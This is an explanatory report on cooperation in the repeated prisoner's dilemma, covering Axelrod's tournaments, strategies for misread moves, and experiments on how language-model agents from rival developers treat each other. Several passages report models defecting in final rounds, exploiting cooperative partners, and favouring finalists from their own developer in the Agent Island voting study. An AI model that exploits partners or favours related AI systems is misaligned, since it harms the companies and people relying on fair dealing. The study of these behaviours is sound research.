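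Handling two liars is easier than handling a market in which many companies can gain by damaging a competitor's reputation. The agents also had a shared format for their gossip. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the researchers defined the digits, several models did worse than with full messages. Agents can explain in a sentence why another agent withheld cooperation, which a record of its actions alone doesn't show.

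### Does the form of the memory matter?

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied how agents saw their history in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They ran GPT-5.2 against fixed strategies and against a copy of itself, with 30 runs for each version. Most of these changes moved the cooperation rate by less than ten percentage points.

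Changing the format of the agent's instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, either in a plain paragraph or in a list of bullet points. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

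These experiments changed how the history was presented without removing any of it, so they don't show how the models behave when history is missing. But the results do imply that an agent's memory is hard to judge from its behavior. If a rival's agent suddenly stops retaliating, it may have lost its records, or its developer may only have reformatted the prompt.

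## Which strategies do well when moves are misread?

An equilibrium strategy is safe only when a developer knows what the other side will play. Rival developers rarely know this, so they also need rules that do well against a mixture of unknown partners. Since around 1980, researchers have looked for such rules by running tournaments between computer programs.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time. In each round, a lone defector scored 5 points and its partner 0, while both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. The program with the highest average score over all its matches won. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament against 13 other entries and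 the second against 62. In the second tournament, match lengths weren't revealed in advance, so entrants couldn't write programs that waited until the last round to defect.

Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has. In the large tournament described in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), it beat no opponent in 50,000 repetitions. It won Axelrod's tournaments because he ranked programs by their average payoff, and it cooperated fully with most entries while losing only slightly to the rest. Rapoport, Seale and Colman argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer* that its success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the other participants.

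Axelrod thought tit-for-tat did well because it retaliates, forgives, never defects first, doesn't try to outscore its partner and is easy to understand. But his programs also had an accurate record of every move, so tit-for-tat never punished cooperation by mistake.

Luck also played some part in tit-for-tat's win. Knight, Campbell and colleagues ran the surviving original code 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program usually plays like tit-for-tat, but it can end a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time.

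The programs also cooperated often, in 75% of rounds on average. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

### Adding mistakes

Tournament organisers usually add noise by changing moves at random. For example, a program chooses to cooperate, but the computer plays a defection for it. If nobody tells the program about the change, this is much like a misreading, because the program chose to cooperate but its partner saw a defection. The main difference is that a changed move also lowers the partner's payoff.

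*Is it Accidental or Intentional* (Au and Nau, 2006) collects several results for tit-for-tat under noise. The table also includes one from Knight and colleagues.

| Tournament | Noise | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's first, rerun by Axelrod | 1% misreadings | 1st |
| Axelrod's second, rerun by Donninger in 1986 | 10% misreadings | 6th of 21 |
| Axelrod's second, rerun by Knight and colleagues | 1% changed moves | below 10th of 63 |
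| A 2005 competition | 10% changed moves | 33rd of 165 |

The tournaments in the table differ in their entrants as well as their noise, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes. Knight and colleagues isolated it by keeping the same 63 entries and adding 1% noise, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. They point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected noise.

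Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a tournament to find strategies that cope with noise. The effective strategies in it were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Both tournaments are evidence against tit-for-tat, but the strategies that did well were different. In Knight and colleagues' noisy rerun, programs that cooperated *less* than their partners performed better.

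### Why the field decides the winner

The invoice game shows how both results can be right. Suppose agents misread one report in twenty. The table gives the long-run average payoff per day for three rules: tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat (which forgives a third of the reports that appear empty), and withholding every day.

| Payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against a constant withholder |
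|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1.79 | 1.92 | 0.63 |
| Constant withholder | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

If an agent faces nine tit-for-tat agents and one that always withholds, the generous rule does best, averaging 1.67 compared with 1.45 for tit-for-tat. If the nine follow the generous rule instead, tit-for-tat does slightly better, averaging 1.80 compared with 1.79. If all ten opponents withhold every day, the best rule is to withhold too.

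Generosity helps most against tit-for-tat agents because they can't end a feud themselves. Generous partners already end feuds, so being generous to them adds only about 0.02 a day, while a generous agent loses 0.32 more than a tit-for-tat agent does to each partner that always withholds. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than generosity once about one agent in twenty always withholds and the rest are generous.

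Wu and Axelrod (1995) found a similar pattern when they added new rules to the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament, with 1% noise. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against programs that had not adapted to noise, but a "contrite" version of tit-for-tat was the better choice against programs that had.

New entrants can also change the ranking when there is no noise. Knight and colleagues worked out how Axelrod's tournament would have ended with any one, two, three or four of 209 more recent strategies added. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one extra entry and between 61% and 75% of those with two, three or four. But when all 209 joined at once, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished below it. Learning algorithms had produced most of the leading strategies by training them against strategies in the same collection,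 which gave them an advantage.

How well a strategy does also depends on the amount of noise. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, tested 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments with random fields. In the 5,661 noisy tournaments where the error rate was below 50%, harsh rules did well. Grim trigger, called "Grudger" in the paper, typically outranked 93% of the field, and even constant defection outranked 91%. Since the error rates were random, about half of these tournaments had more than 25% noise, the level at which forgiving strategies stop deterring defection in the invoice game, however patient the agents are. Advice to forgive therefore applies when partners are usually honest and the evidence is usually right.

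### Owning up to a mistake

An agent playing *contrite tit-for-tat* retaliates as in ordinary tit-for-tat, except when it knows that it deserved its partner's defection. If it defects by accident, it accepts one round of punishment and keeps cooperating.

This works only if the agent knows about its mistake. Suppose two contrite invoice agents have been sharing every day. In the first case below, A's report bounces on day 1 and both agents get a delivery failure notice. In the second, A's report arrives but B misreads it as empty.

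| Day | A's report bounces, and both know | B misreads A's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B receives nothing | B believes the report is empty |
| 2 | A shares, B withholds | A shares, B withholds |
| 3 | Both share | A withholds, B shares |
| 4 | Both share | A shares, B withholds |

In the first case, A knows why B withheld on day 2, so it doesn't retaliate. In the second, A knows it sent a full report, so it punishes B on day 3. B thinks its own withholding was justified, so it retaliates in turn, and the two end up in the same feud as ordinary tit-for-tat agents.

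Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a move, not in reading one. Au and Nau note that contrition is less useful when a program can't tell whether noise has changed its own move. For agents from rival developers, contrition could help after failures recorded on the sender's side, such as a bounced message or a crashed tool, but not when the receiver privately misjudges a move.

Wu and Axelrod also tested *Pavlov*, which repeats its last move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. If one of two Pavlov agents misreads a report, it withholds the next day. Its partner gets no report, so it switches to withholding the day after. Both then get a low payoff and switch back to sharing. The feud lasts two days, and neither agent has to know who was at fault. But against a constant withholder, Pavlov gets a low payoff every day, so it keeps switching and sends a report every other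 day without getting one back. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Pavlov performed poorly in Wu and Axelrod's tournament, while generous and contrite tit-for-tat performed strongly.

### Telling accident from intent

An agent can also try to work out whether a defection was deliberate. Au and Nau were inspired by a British officer's story about the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers on both sides had left cover when a German salvo landed. The British swore at the Germans until a German soldier climbed up, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau explain that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

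Their program, the *Derived Belief Strategy* (DBS), looks for the same kind of consistency without any apology. It works in four steps:

- It estimates how likely the partner is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.
- If the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, the program treats that response as a rule.
- If the partner then breaks the rule, the program counts the violation but doesn't yet change its view of the partner. The count returns to zero if the partner next follows the rule in the same situation.
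- If the count passes a limit, which was four in the most successful version, the program concludes that the partner's behaviour has changed and adjusts its own play.

Suppose invoice agent A has learned that B always shares after a day on which both shared. If A misreads one report in ten, the chance that it misreads five particular reports from an honest B is one in 100,000, so A will almost never blame B by mistake. The method also helps when B misreads a report that A did send. B may withhold once in retaliation, but A treats this as an accident and keeps sharing. Unlike contrition, this doesn't require A to know that anything went wrong with its own report.

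The delay lets a real cheat go unpunished for a few rounds, but DBS is harder to exploit than a rule that tolerates isolated defections, such as *tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner that withholds every other day never provokes tit-for-two-tats, and earns 2.5 a day in the invoice game while tit-for-two-tats earns 1. DBS would count each of these defections as a violation of the same rule, and the count would pass four in about ten days.

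Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in the 2005 competition, which had 165 programs, 200-round matches and a 10% chance that each move would be changed. All nine finished in the top 25, and the best came third. The next table shows how three programs fared against the 105 programs that did not belong to a colluding team.

| Share of rounds | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Best version of DBS |
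|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 33% | 55% | 54% |
| Only the partner defects | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Only the program defects | 20% | 11% | 13% |
| Both defect | 27% | 14% | 19% |

DBS cooperated with its partners about as often as tit-for-two-tats did, but partners took advantage of DBS less often. At these rates, DBS would earn about 1.66 a round with the invoice payoffs, compared with 1.57 for tit-for-two-tats and 1.53 for tit-for-tat.

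The program got some help from other entries, because Au and Nau had submitted 20 programs, about an eighth of the total, and most of the DBS versions cooperated with each other. But it later did well against a different set of opponents, coming first among 176 strategies in a tournament with 5% noise and 12th in one without noise, according to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments, however, where the error rate could be anything up to 100%, it ranked highly only when there was no noise.

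Au and Nau acknowledge that DBS works best when its partner is predictable, and many tournament programs follow fixed rules. An LLM agent's choices can change with the layout of its prompt, so DBS may have few stable rules to learn. A sudden change in behaviour could also last long enough to pass the limit even though nobody had decided to cheat.

### When teams win

The two programs that beat DBS in 2005 were each the "master" of a team of 20 programs by a single entrant. The programs opened each match with an agreed series of moves to identify themselves. If a master and one of its "slaves" recognised each other, the master then defected every round and the slave cooperated. The slaves always defected against everyone else.

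A team from the University of Southampton introduced this method in a 2004 competition for the anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments. According to Glynatsi and Knight, the team submitted 60 of the 233 entries and took the top three places. Bertram (2004) noted in *Iterated PD* that by defecting against outsiders, the team also lowered the scores of rivals that were willing to cooperate.

The masters' scores are a poor measure of how good their rules were. In 2005 the winning master averaged 433.8 points a match and the best version of DBS 408.0, but the master and its slaves together averaged only 379.9, less than tit-for-tat's 388.2. Au and Nau calculate that DBS would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs. The teams also reduced cooperation in the competition as a whole. Programs outside the teams cooperated with each other in 31% of rounds, but across all 165 programs the figure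 was 13%.

A company that ran a team of agents would usually have no reason to sacrifice some of them to raise another's score. In the invoice game, two of its agents earn 4 between them if both share, but only 3 if one exploits the other. Sacrificing agents helps in a tournament because the best single score wins, whereas a company collects the earnings of all its agents. The company may still have a reason to attack outsiders, because it may gain when its competitors do badly.

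Noise made it harder for the teams to work together. Because each move had a 10% chance of changing, a perfectly coordinated master would have exploited its slaves in 81% of rounds. The winner did so in 64%. A third team did so in only 10%, and its master and slaves both defected in 77% of rounds, probably because they often failed to recognise each other. Agents that identify themselves by cryptographic signature instead of by their moves would not have this difficulty.

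### Strategies written by language models

A company can also ask a language model to write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing each move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three kinds of prompt. The first kind described the game. The second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third began with a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided the language of game theory. Each model wrote 25 strategies in plain language for each combination of attitude and prompt, and GPT-4o turned them all into code.

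Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs. In some matches, noise gave each move a 10% chance of changing. Without noise, cooperative strategies written from the first prompt cooperated with each other in almost every round. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 30% of rounds against each other and 26% against cooperative strategies. Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated in 21% and 15%, respectively. The neutral strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones, and both usually resembled tit-for-tat.

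The table shows the average payoff per round when two strategies with the same attitude met.

| Model and prompt | Cooperative, no noise | Cooperative, 10% noise | Aggressive, no noise | Aggressive, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, game described | 3.00 | 2.62 | 1.81 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o, with self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o, realistic situation | 2.82 | 2.74 | 1.65 | 1.93 |
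| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game described | 2.99 | 2.07 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, realistic situation | 2.64 | 2.51 | 1.64 | 2.19 |

Two players that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 under this noise, and two that toss a coin every round would average 2.25. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies scored between these figures. With the first two prompts, Claude's cooperated almost perfectly without noise but did worse than coin-tossing with it, so a test with visible moves would have missed this weakness.

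Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their running total with the opponent's, which GPT-4o's did not. This may partly explain why Claude's strategies had trouble with misread moves. Random errors nearly always leave one player behind, so a strategy that retaliates whenever it is behind will keep retaliating. Claude's strategies handled errors much better when the prompt described a realistic situation.

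With noise, aggressive strategies earned no more than cooperative or neutral ones against any type of opponent, and usually less. But noise reduced their disadvantage, which helped them spread. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players, starting with four of each attitude, in which successful attitudes gradually replaced unsuccessful ones. When the prompt included self-criticism, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 16% of runs without noise and 37% with it. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 19% to 28%.

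Noise didn't give aggressive strategies a clear advantage. It mostly left the outcome to chance, judging by the third of the time that each attitude would prevail if all did equally well. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can still hide aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

Both models date from 2024, so their successors may write better strategies. Each model's strategies played only against strategies from the same model or standard programs written by people, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4o's strategies would fare against Claude's. One advantage of the approach is that a company can read and test such a strategy before using it, although its rival normally can't.

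### How people handle imperfect evidence

In laboratory experiments, people tend to respond to noise by becoming more patient with their partners. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), a computer sometimes changed the participants' intended moves. People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were *lenient*, meaning they didn't retaliate after a single defection. Many were also *forgiving*, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

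In the invoice game, leniency greatly reduces undeserved punishment. If an agent misreads one report in twenty, tit-for-tat first punishes an honest partner after about 20 days on average. An agent that punishes only after two empty reports in a row first does so after about 420 days. But a partner who understands this rule can exploit it by withholding every other day.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) note in *It's Payback Time* that participants in the 2012 experiment widely used strategies from the tit-for-tat family, even though these were not equilibria. People evidently cooperated without the exact probabilities that belief-free equilibrium requires.

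In 2019 Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared games with the same payoffs in which participants saw past moves perfectly, through a noisy signal that both players shared, or through noisy signals that each player saw alone. Participants sustained cooperation in all three cases, including the one with private signals, where cooperation is hardest in theory. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient with noisy signals than with perfect evidence. This agrees with Matsushima and colleagues' finding that people retaliate more severely when their evidence is accurate.

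Rival developers can't count on the same result. People in an experiment usually come from the same pool of volunteers, so a lenient player is likely to meet others who are lenient too. An agent that waits for a second empty report before retaliating may instead meet one that its developer has tuned to withhold every other day.

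## How do agents built on different developers' models treat each other when moves are visible?

When nothing is hidden, each invoice agent sees every report its partner sends and has the full record of earlier days. In theory, the agents can then sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/2. How real models behave under these conditions is the baseline for judging the effect of hiding moves. The most direct evidence comes from *cross-play*, in which agents built on different models play each other, but many experiments match models only with copies of themselves or with fixed programs.

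### How much models differ

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds and every earlier move. Sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination. The other nine, which Affonso classes as frontier models, played only the programs, with one trial each.

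The models behaved similarly in coordination games and auctions, but their cooperation rates in the cooperation games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a review of experiments in which people cooperated in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

The table shows ten of the models. The third column, calculated from Affonso's counts, gives the share of partners' moves that were cooperative.

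| Model | Opponents | Partners' cooperation | Model's cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | programs | 72% | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | models and programs | 62% | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | programs | 68% | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | models and programs | 56% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | programs | 66% | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
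| Claude Haiku 4.5 | models and programs | 50% | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | models and programs | 39% | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.3 | programs | 53% | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | models and programs | 37% | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | models and programs | 31% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these models reciprocate to some degree, and Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more after a defection. The Gemini 3 models almost never cooperated right after a defection, so Affonso compares them to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat never cooperates then either. These rates can't distinguish the two strategies, which differ in how they treat a partner that defected once and then cooperates again.

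The overall ranking also depends on which partners each model played. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated 72% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperated 50% of the time. Based on their measured responses, Opus and Haiku would have cooperated about 49% and 37% of the time if both had faced an even mix of cooperation and defection. That would reduce the gap between their cooperation rates from 32 percentage points to 12. This adjustment is rough, because a partner's cooperation partly depends on the model's own. Still, it weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models much more cooperative.

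Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Knowing that a rival's agent runs on an OpenAI model therefore helps little in predicting how it will behave, although Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation. Affonso had between one and eight models per developer and did not formally test the differences between developers.

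The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent. Its description of the design gives 54,560 trials for the 16 models and about 3,300 for the other nine, which together exceed the stated total of 51,906. Its list of models gives 47,969 and 3,937, which add up to that total, so the design description is probably wrong.

### Would two reciprocators keep cooperating?

The long-run formula used earlier for tit-for-tat gives a sense of what such rates could mean. If two agents share with probability p after a report and q after a missing one, and never misread each other, each ends up sharing on a fraction q/(1 − p + q) of days. For two agents with Claude Opus 4.6's rates, this is

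0.045/(0.072 + 0.045) ≈ 38%.

For two agents with Gemini 3 Flash's rates it is about 2%. If a Claude agent plays with a Gemini agent, the Claude agent ends up sharing on about 18% of days and the Gemini agent on about 15%.

Cooperation declines in this calculation even though both agents see every move, because each occasionally defects on a partner that has just cooperated, and neither forgives often enough to restore cooperation. If the Claude agents forgave 20% of defections instead of 4.5%, they would share on about 74% of days. The decline is slow enough that a ten-round experiment would end before much of it occurred. Two agents with Claude Opus 4.6's rates that both start by sharing would still share about 59% of the time on day 10.

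These figures are only an illustration, because Affonso's rates are averages over many opponents, ten games and all rounds, and a model may not follow them as a rule. Suppose a model always continues mutual cooperation, but keeps defecting after it has exploited a partner and always defects in the last round. It would cooperate less than 100% of the time after a partner cooperated, yet two copies that both cooperated in the first round would keep cooperating until the last. To distinguish this model from one that follows the average rates, a researcher has to know how it responds to each combination of its own previous move and its partner's.

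### Strategies, one outcome at a time

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The prompt labelled the moves L and R and used Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

All five models always continued mutual cooperation. They differed in what they did after something had gone wrong:

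- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when its partner had just exploited it. It cooperated again after mutual defection.
- GPT-4o defected after every outcome except mutual cooperation, which makes its strategy grim trigger.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro defected in 18% of opening rounds. It nearly always kept exploiting a partner it had just exploited, and after mutual defection it cooperated 42% of the time.
- GPT-5 always defected after its partner exploited it, and cooperated about half the time after exploiting its partner.
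- Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that sometimes cooperated right after its partner had exploited it, in 26% of trials.

Claude's strategy, which game theorists call *Forgiver*, ends feuds quickly but is slightly exploitable. In the invoice game, a partner that withholds every day gets a report every other day, starting with the first. It earns 3 and 1 on alternate days, which averages 2 in the long run, the same as honest sharing. Because the 3 comes first, withholding is worth slightly more than sharing whenever δ is below 1. At δ = 0.9, the partner averages 2.05 a day, while the Claude agent averages about 0.5.

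Pal and colleagues then ran simulated tournaments between the strategies they had measured, under 15 sets of conditions. Claude's strategy won under 12 of them. It did well because the other models' strategies were also mostly cooperative, and it would have done worse in a population with many strategies that always defect.

They also tested whether the models respond to the length of the game, by stating that each round had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of being the last. With these payoffs, grim trigger deters defection when δ, the chance of another round, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so it just works even at a 50% chance of stopping. Claude played Forgiver at every level. Llama switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, and it played that equilibrium strategy at every level without adjusting to the odds. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the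 game got shorter, as theory predicts, but their strategies were not equilibria.

The five models also played each other directly for ten rounds, in all 15 possible pairings, including each model against a copy of itself. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of all its games and in no other round, and the other four models never defected. This is the clearest evidence that large models from rival developers can cooperate when they see each other's moves. But the games were short, and the prompt gave the models no company to represent.

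### What happens in the last round

Agents that know which round is last can defect in it without facing retaliation, so that round separates agents that cooperate to avoid punishment from those that cooperate for other reasons. Affonso's data show how often models cooperated in particular rounds of the ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
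| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, since their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit until the end of the game. Affonso acknowledges that they may also not realize the last round is different. Except for GPT-5 Nano, the models in the table played only fixed programs here, so we can't tell from the figures how a Claude agent would react to a rival's agent that betrayed it on the last day of one contract and then signed another.

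Affonso points to the reputation-building equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues to explain the Gemini models' behavior. Reciprocating until the last round and then defecting is a simpler rule that fits the figures just as well. GPT-4.1 shows the same sudden drop in cooperation, so the pattern is not limited to Google's models.

Looking only one round ahead does limited harm. If an invoice agent shares for nine days and withholds on the tenth, its company gains 1 and its partner loses 2, out of about 20 each. A partner that expects this and withholds on day 9 is a greater danger, because each side could then withhold earlier and earlier until neither shares at all. No model in the table showed a sharp drop in cooperation in round 9 in anticipation of round 10.

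### Do developers have a style?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put models from OpenAI and Google into populations of 24 agents alongside ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each phase, strategies with above-average scores were given more agents, while those with low scores lost agents or died out. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their total score and gave them the record of the match and the chance that each round would be the last.

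In tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Google's models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt them in hostile populations, and they died out in one tournament. The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most willing to restore cooperation after either side defected, and did better than OpenAI's model in their matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these differences persistent "strategic fingerprints", but they ran each tournament only once, and in all but the last one the models mostly played programs instead of each other.

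Affonso tested the more capable models from those tournaments and found the same order. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%. The order reversed among their successors, with Gemini 3 Flash cooperating 56.8% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. A company that had learned in 2025 to trust OpenAI's small models and distrust Google's would have misjudged the next generation of both.

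The next table compares successive models of roughly the same class. Each row uses models that Affonso tested against the same kinds of opponents.

| Line of models | Cooperation in successive versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
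| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

The two trends Affonso emphasises, a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google, do not hold across each company's whole range. The 33-fold figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Between the Mini models, cooperation fell by a factor of eight. Cooperation by OpenAI's larger models fell and then largely recovered, while Google's Pro models became less cooperative from one version to the next. The figures for the larger models are less certain than those for the small ones because they come from 56 to 90 games each.

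Results from older models do not suggest a general trend either. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person in games of 100 rounds. So nobody can predict a new version's behaviour from its predecessor's. If a company replaces the model behind its invoice agent, its partner may face an agent that behaves very differently under the same name and signature, even though all the moves are still visible.

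### Favouring models from the same developer

However cooperative a model is in general, it might prefer partners from its own developer. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) found some evidence of this in a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games with players drawn from 49 models, and never put two copies of the same model in one game.

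In games where the two finalists came from different developers, a model was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if they shared a developer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.7 to 11.8 points. The estimates for individual developers are less certain:

| Finalist's developer | Extra support from models of the same developer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
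| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly different from zero. But Google's estimate has a wide margin of error, so the data don't show that OpenAI's models are more partial than Google's.

The game hid which model was which, so the voters could respond only to what the finalists had written and done. They may have recognised a related model, or they may have preferred arguments similar to their own. Either could put agents from rival developers at a disadvantage, for example when a company's agent chooses among several suppliers' agents. But voters in this game gave up nothing by their choice, and Murphy notes that the models received no reward for winning, so the study does not show that a model would give up part of its own payoff for a related model.

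Telling a model that its partner resembles it can change whether it cooperates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, first giving each a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its partner was. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose almost at random at every score.

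That range includes three quarters, the threshold at which an invoice agent should share if it treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. The match may be a coincidence, because a similarity score is not the probability that two agents will make the same choice. Still, the result suggests that two agents from one developer could cooperate in a single round if they knew they shared an origin, while agents from rival developers, told truthfully that they differ, would defect. The rivals would then need repeated rounds and retaliation to sustain cooperation.

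### Seeing a move without using it

Reciprocity requires agents to see each other's moves and respond to them. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do respond, using five models that a company might deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These include some of the newest models in any cross-play experiment of this kind.

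Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total reaches 120 by the end, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with a probability that the experimenters set in advance. After each round, every player sees what the others contributed. In 1,500 of the games, the six players were a mix of two developers' models.

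An equal share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. In games against copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed about this much at every positive level of risk, and four kept contributing even when the risk was zero and contributions were wasted. When the other five players were scripts that never contributed, so the group could not reach its target, every model still contributed something.

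Poor reasoning does not fully explain this. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan would earn more at each level of risk, but they did not adjust their contributions to match. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar gap in GPT-4, which could predict a partner's alternating pattern in another game but did not act on the prediction.

When the group mixed models, one player's shortfall in the last round could make everyone miss the target. Suppose all six players contribute exactly 2 units per round, but one keeps its final 2, so the pool ends at 118 instead of the required 120. If the risk of losing everything is 90%, the player that held back has a one in ten chance of keeping its 22 units, for an average of 2.2. Its partners average 2. All six would have kept 20 if it had contributed. Defecting in the last round gains a player a little in the prisoner's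 dilemma, but here it leaves every player much worse off on average. Groups could absorb the shortfall if they included a model that contributed more than its share.

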